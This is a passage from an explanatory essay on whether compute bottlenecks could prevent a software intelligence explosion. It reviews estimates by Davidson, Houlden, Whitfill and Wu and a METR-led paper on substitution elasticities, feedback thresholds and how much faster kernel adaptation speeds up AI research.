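Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide to AI research. The factory data cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion would involve changes of many orders of magnitude. The data also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production to suit the inputs they have, and the measured elasticity moves closer to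 1. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work within weeks.

Davidson also argued that the scarce input is experiments, not chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same hardware. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative. Davidson replied that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips.

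The reply about past progress is strong evidence against a strict need for full-size experiments, but the evidence for any particular value of ρ is weak. Davidson chose a range from −0.2 to 0 largely because he found lower ceilings implausible after talking to AI researchers and listing what abundant labour could do. In a survey that Davidson and Houlden cite, researchers guessed that with a tenth of their computing power, their progress would be 40% slower. That suggests a fairly weak bottleneck, but their guess was about a lab with ordinary human staff.

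Davidson concluded that the choice of ρ within his range would hardly matter in the early stages of an explosion. By the CES formula, however, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress about 10x at ρ = −0.2 and 32x at ρ = 0. He put the chance of an explosion despite bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

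Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were substitutes, so labour could make up for a shortage of chips. When they accounted for the need for experiments to grow with the largest models, the two became complements, and a bottleneck would eventually stop the acceleration. They could not tell from the data which model was right. Both later helped to write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

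The same paper proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so a lab could instead use AI agents as the labour, or ask managers how much they would gain from twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

AI that adapts software to existing chips can raise the ceiling somewhat. If it doubles utilisation from 35% to 70%, the lab has twice as much computing power for experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum pace of progress then rises from 2x to 4x today's pace. But utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so the lab cannot double it again.

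### How quick and how large an explosion could be

In Davidson's first formal model of takeoff, published in 2023, computing power was the main driver of AI progress. The model included spending on chips, research into better hardware and software, and AI that gradually took over more of the work. In a model with growing hardware, a constant delay in adapting AI systems to new chips mainly postpones takeoff. The delay also slows takeoff when the new chips run AI researchers, because it is then part of the feedback loop.

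Davidson and Houlden narrowed the question in 2025 by holding computing power constant from the moment AI can do all AI research. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast as a human, so research labour increases 900-fold. They estimated this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8. After that, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and r falls to zero as software approaches the best that is physically possible.

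They drew thousands of combinations of values from the ranges they thought plausible and counted how often each outcome occurred:

| Amount of AI progress at recent rates | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or about ten doublings. The 1.37x gain from a shorter adaptation delay is less than half a doubling. If Davidson and Houlden are roughly right, time saved on adapting to new chips would contribute little directly to a software explosion.

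The probabilities apply only if AI can already do all AI research, and they depend heavily on judgement. The hardest value to estimate was how far software could still improve. The estimate, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, starts from a guess that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. It then adds guesses about how much better than a brain an ideal learner could be.

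Their model assumes that no new hardware arrives, so it includes no effort to adapt to it. Faster kernels for the existing chips would count as software progress, but the model does not separate them from new algorithms. It also assumes that newly created AI researchers can immediately make full use of the lab's chips, which is reasonable for copies of an existing model but less so for a new model design.

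A separate version of the model accounts for the time needed to train new AI systems. If progress becomes twice as fast, training has to take half as long, so the lab uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making its AI systems more capable. In a typical case, the pace of progress then doubles after every six software doublings instead of every five. The chance of three years of progress in one year stays almost the same, at 57% compared with 56%. This result depends on labs continuing to be able to use better software to shorten training runs.

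People asked about real dates were more cautious. In an August 2025 pilot study by METR, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Forecasters with good track records gave 8%. Both figures account for the chance that AI will not be able to automate research by then.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

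Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues compared the feedback with actual data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. For this to happen, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

- **Returns to research:** how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Each has roughly tripled every year, so the estimate is 1.
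- **The effect of capability on research:** how much more research gets done when AI becomes slightly more capable.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability:** how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining the results of many tests. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by an estimated 4.5 points. With returns of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so for progress not to slow, those 4.5 points have to make research about twice as productive. That is a gain of roughly 15% per point.

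They then estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them about four times as productive, compared with little or no measurable benefit in early 2025. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Doubling efficiency would then make research about 1.5 times as productive instead of twice as productive, so acceleration would fade without more people or chips.

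The estimate of 9% is probably too high for the period it covers, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But it is an average, and the benefit per point appears to be rising. The threshold is also uncertain. If returns to research were 1.9, the top of the range that Ho and Whitfill found, each point would need to add only about 8%, and the feedback would already be just strong enough. The two measures of returns are not identical, but the comparison shows how sensitive the conclusion is to a single value. Cunningham and his colleagues call their calibration very rough and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

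Their model also allows for AI being good at only some parts of research. Kernels are their example of a part with a low limit on improvement, because a kernel that runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum can become at most twice as fast. If AI improves only such parts, research speeds up only temporarily, because the remaining parts limit the total gain, as in Amdahl's law.

A METR experiment they cite found a spurt of this kind. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but had almost stopped making progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

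*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of research as a set of tasks, some of which only humans can do. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that need humans. Because the tasks complement each other, the human tasks eventually limit the pace of research if only efficiency improves. Faster kernels increase efficiency. The model leaves out bottlenecks in computing power for training and experiments, so it cannot settle the dispute between Davidson and his critics.

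Adapting software to new hardware matters most in a loop that Cunningham and his colleagues describe but do not try to measure. Better AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. Their equations leave out the time needed to adapt software to those chips. Suppose raising the money and building a data centre takes two years (an invented figure) and adapting the software takes another year. If AI cuts that year to a month, each round of the loop takes 25 months instead of 36. By Burtsev's formula, growth could then be up to 1.44 times as fast for as long as the loop continues, but any further speed-up would have to come from faster financing and construction.
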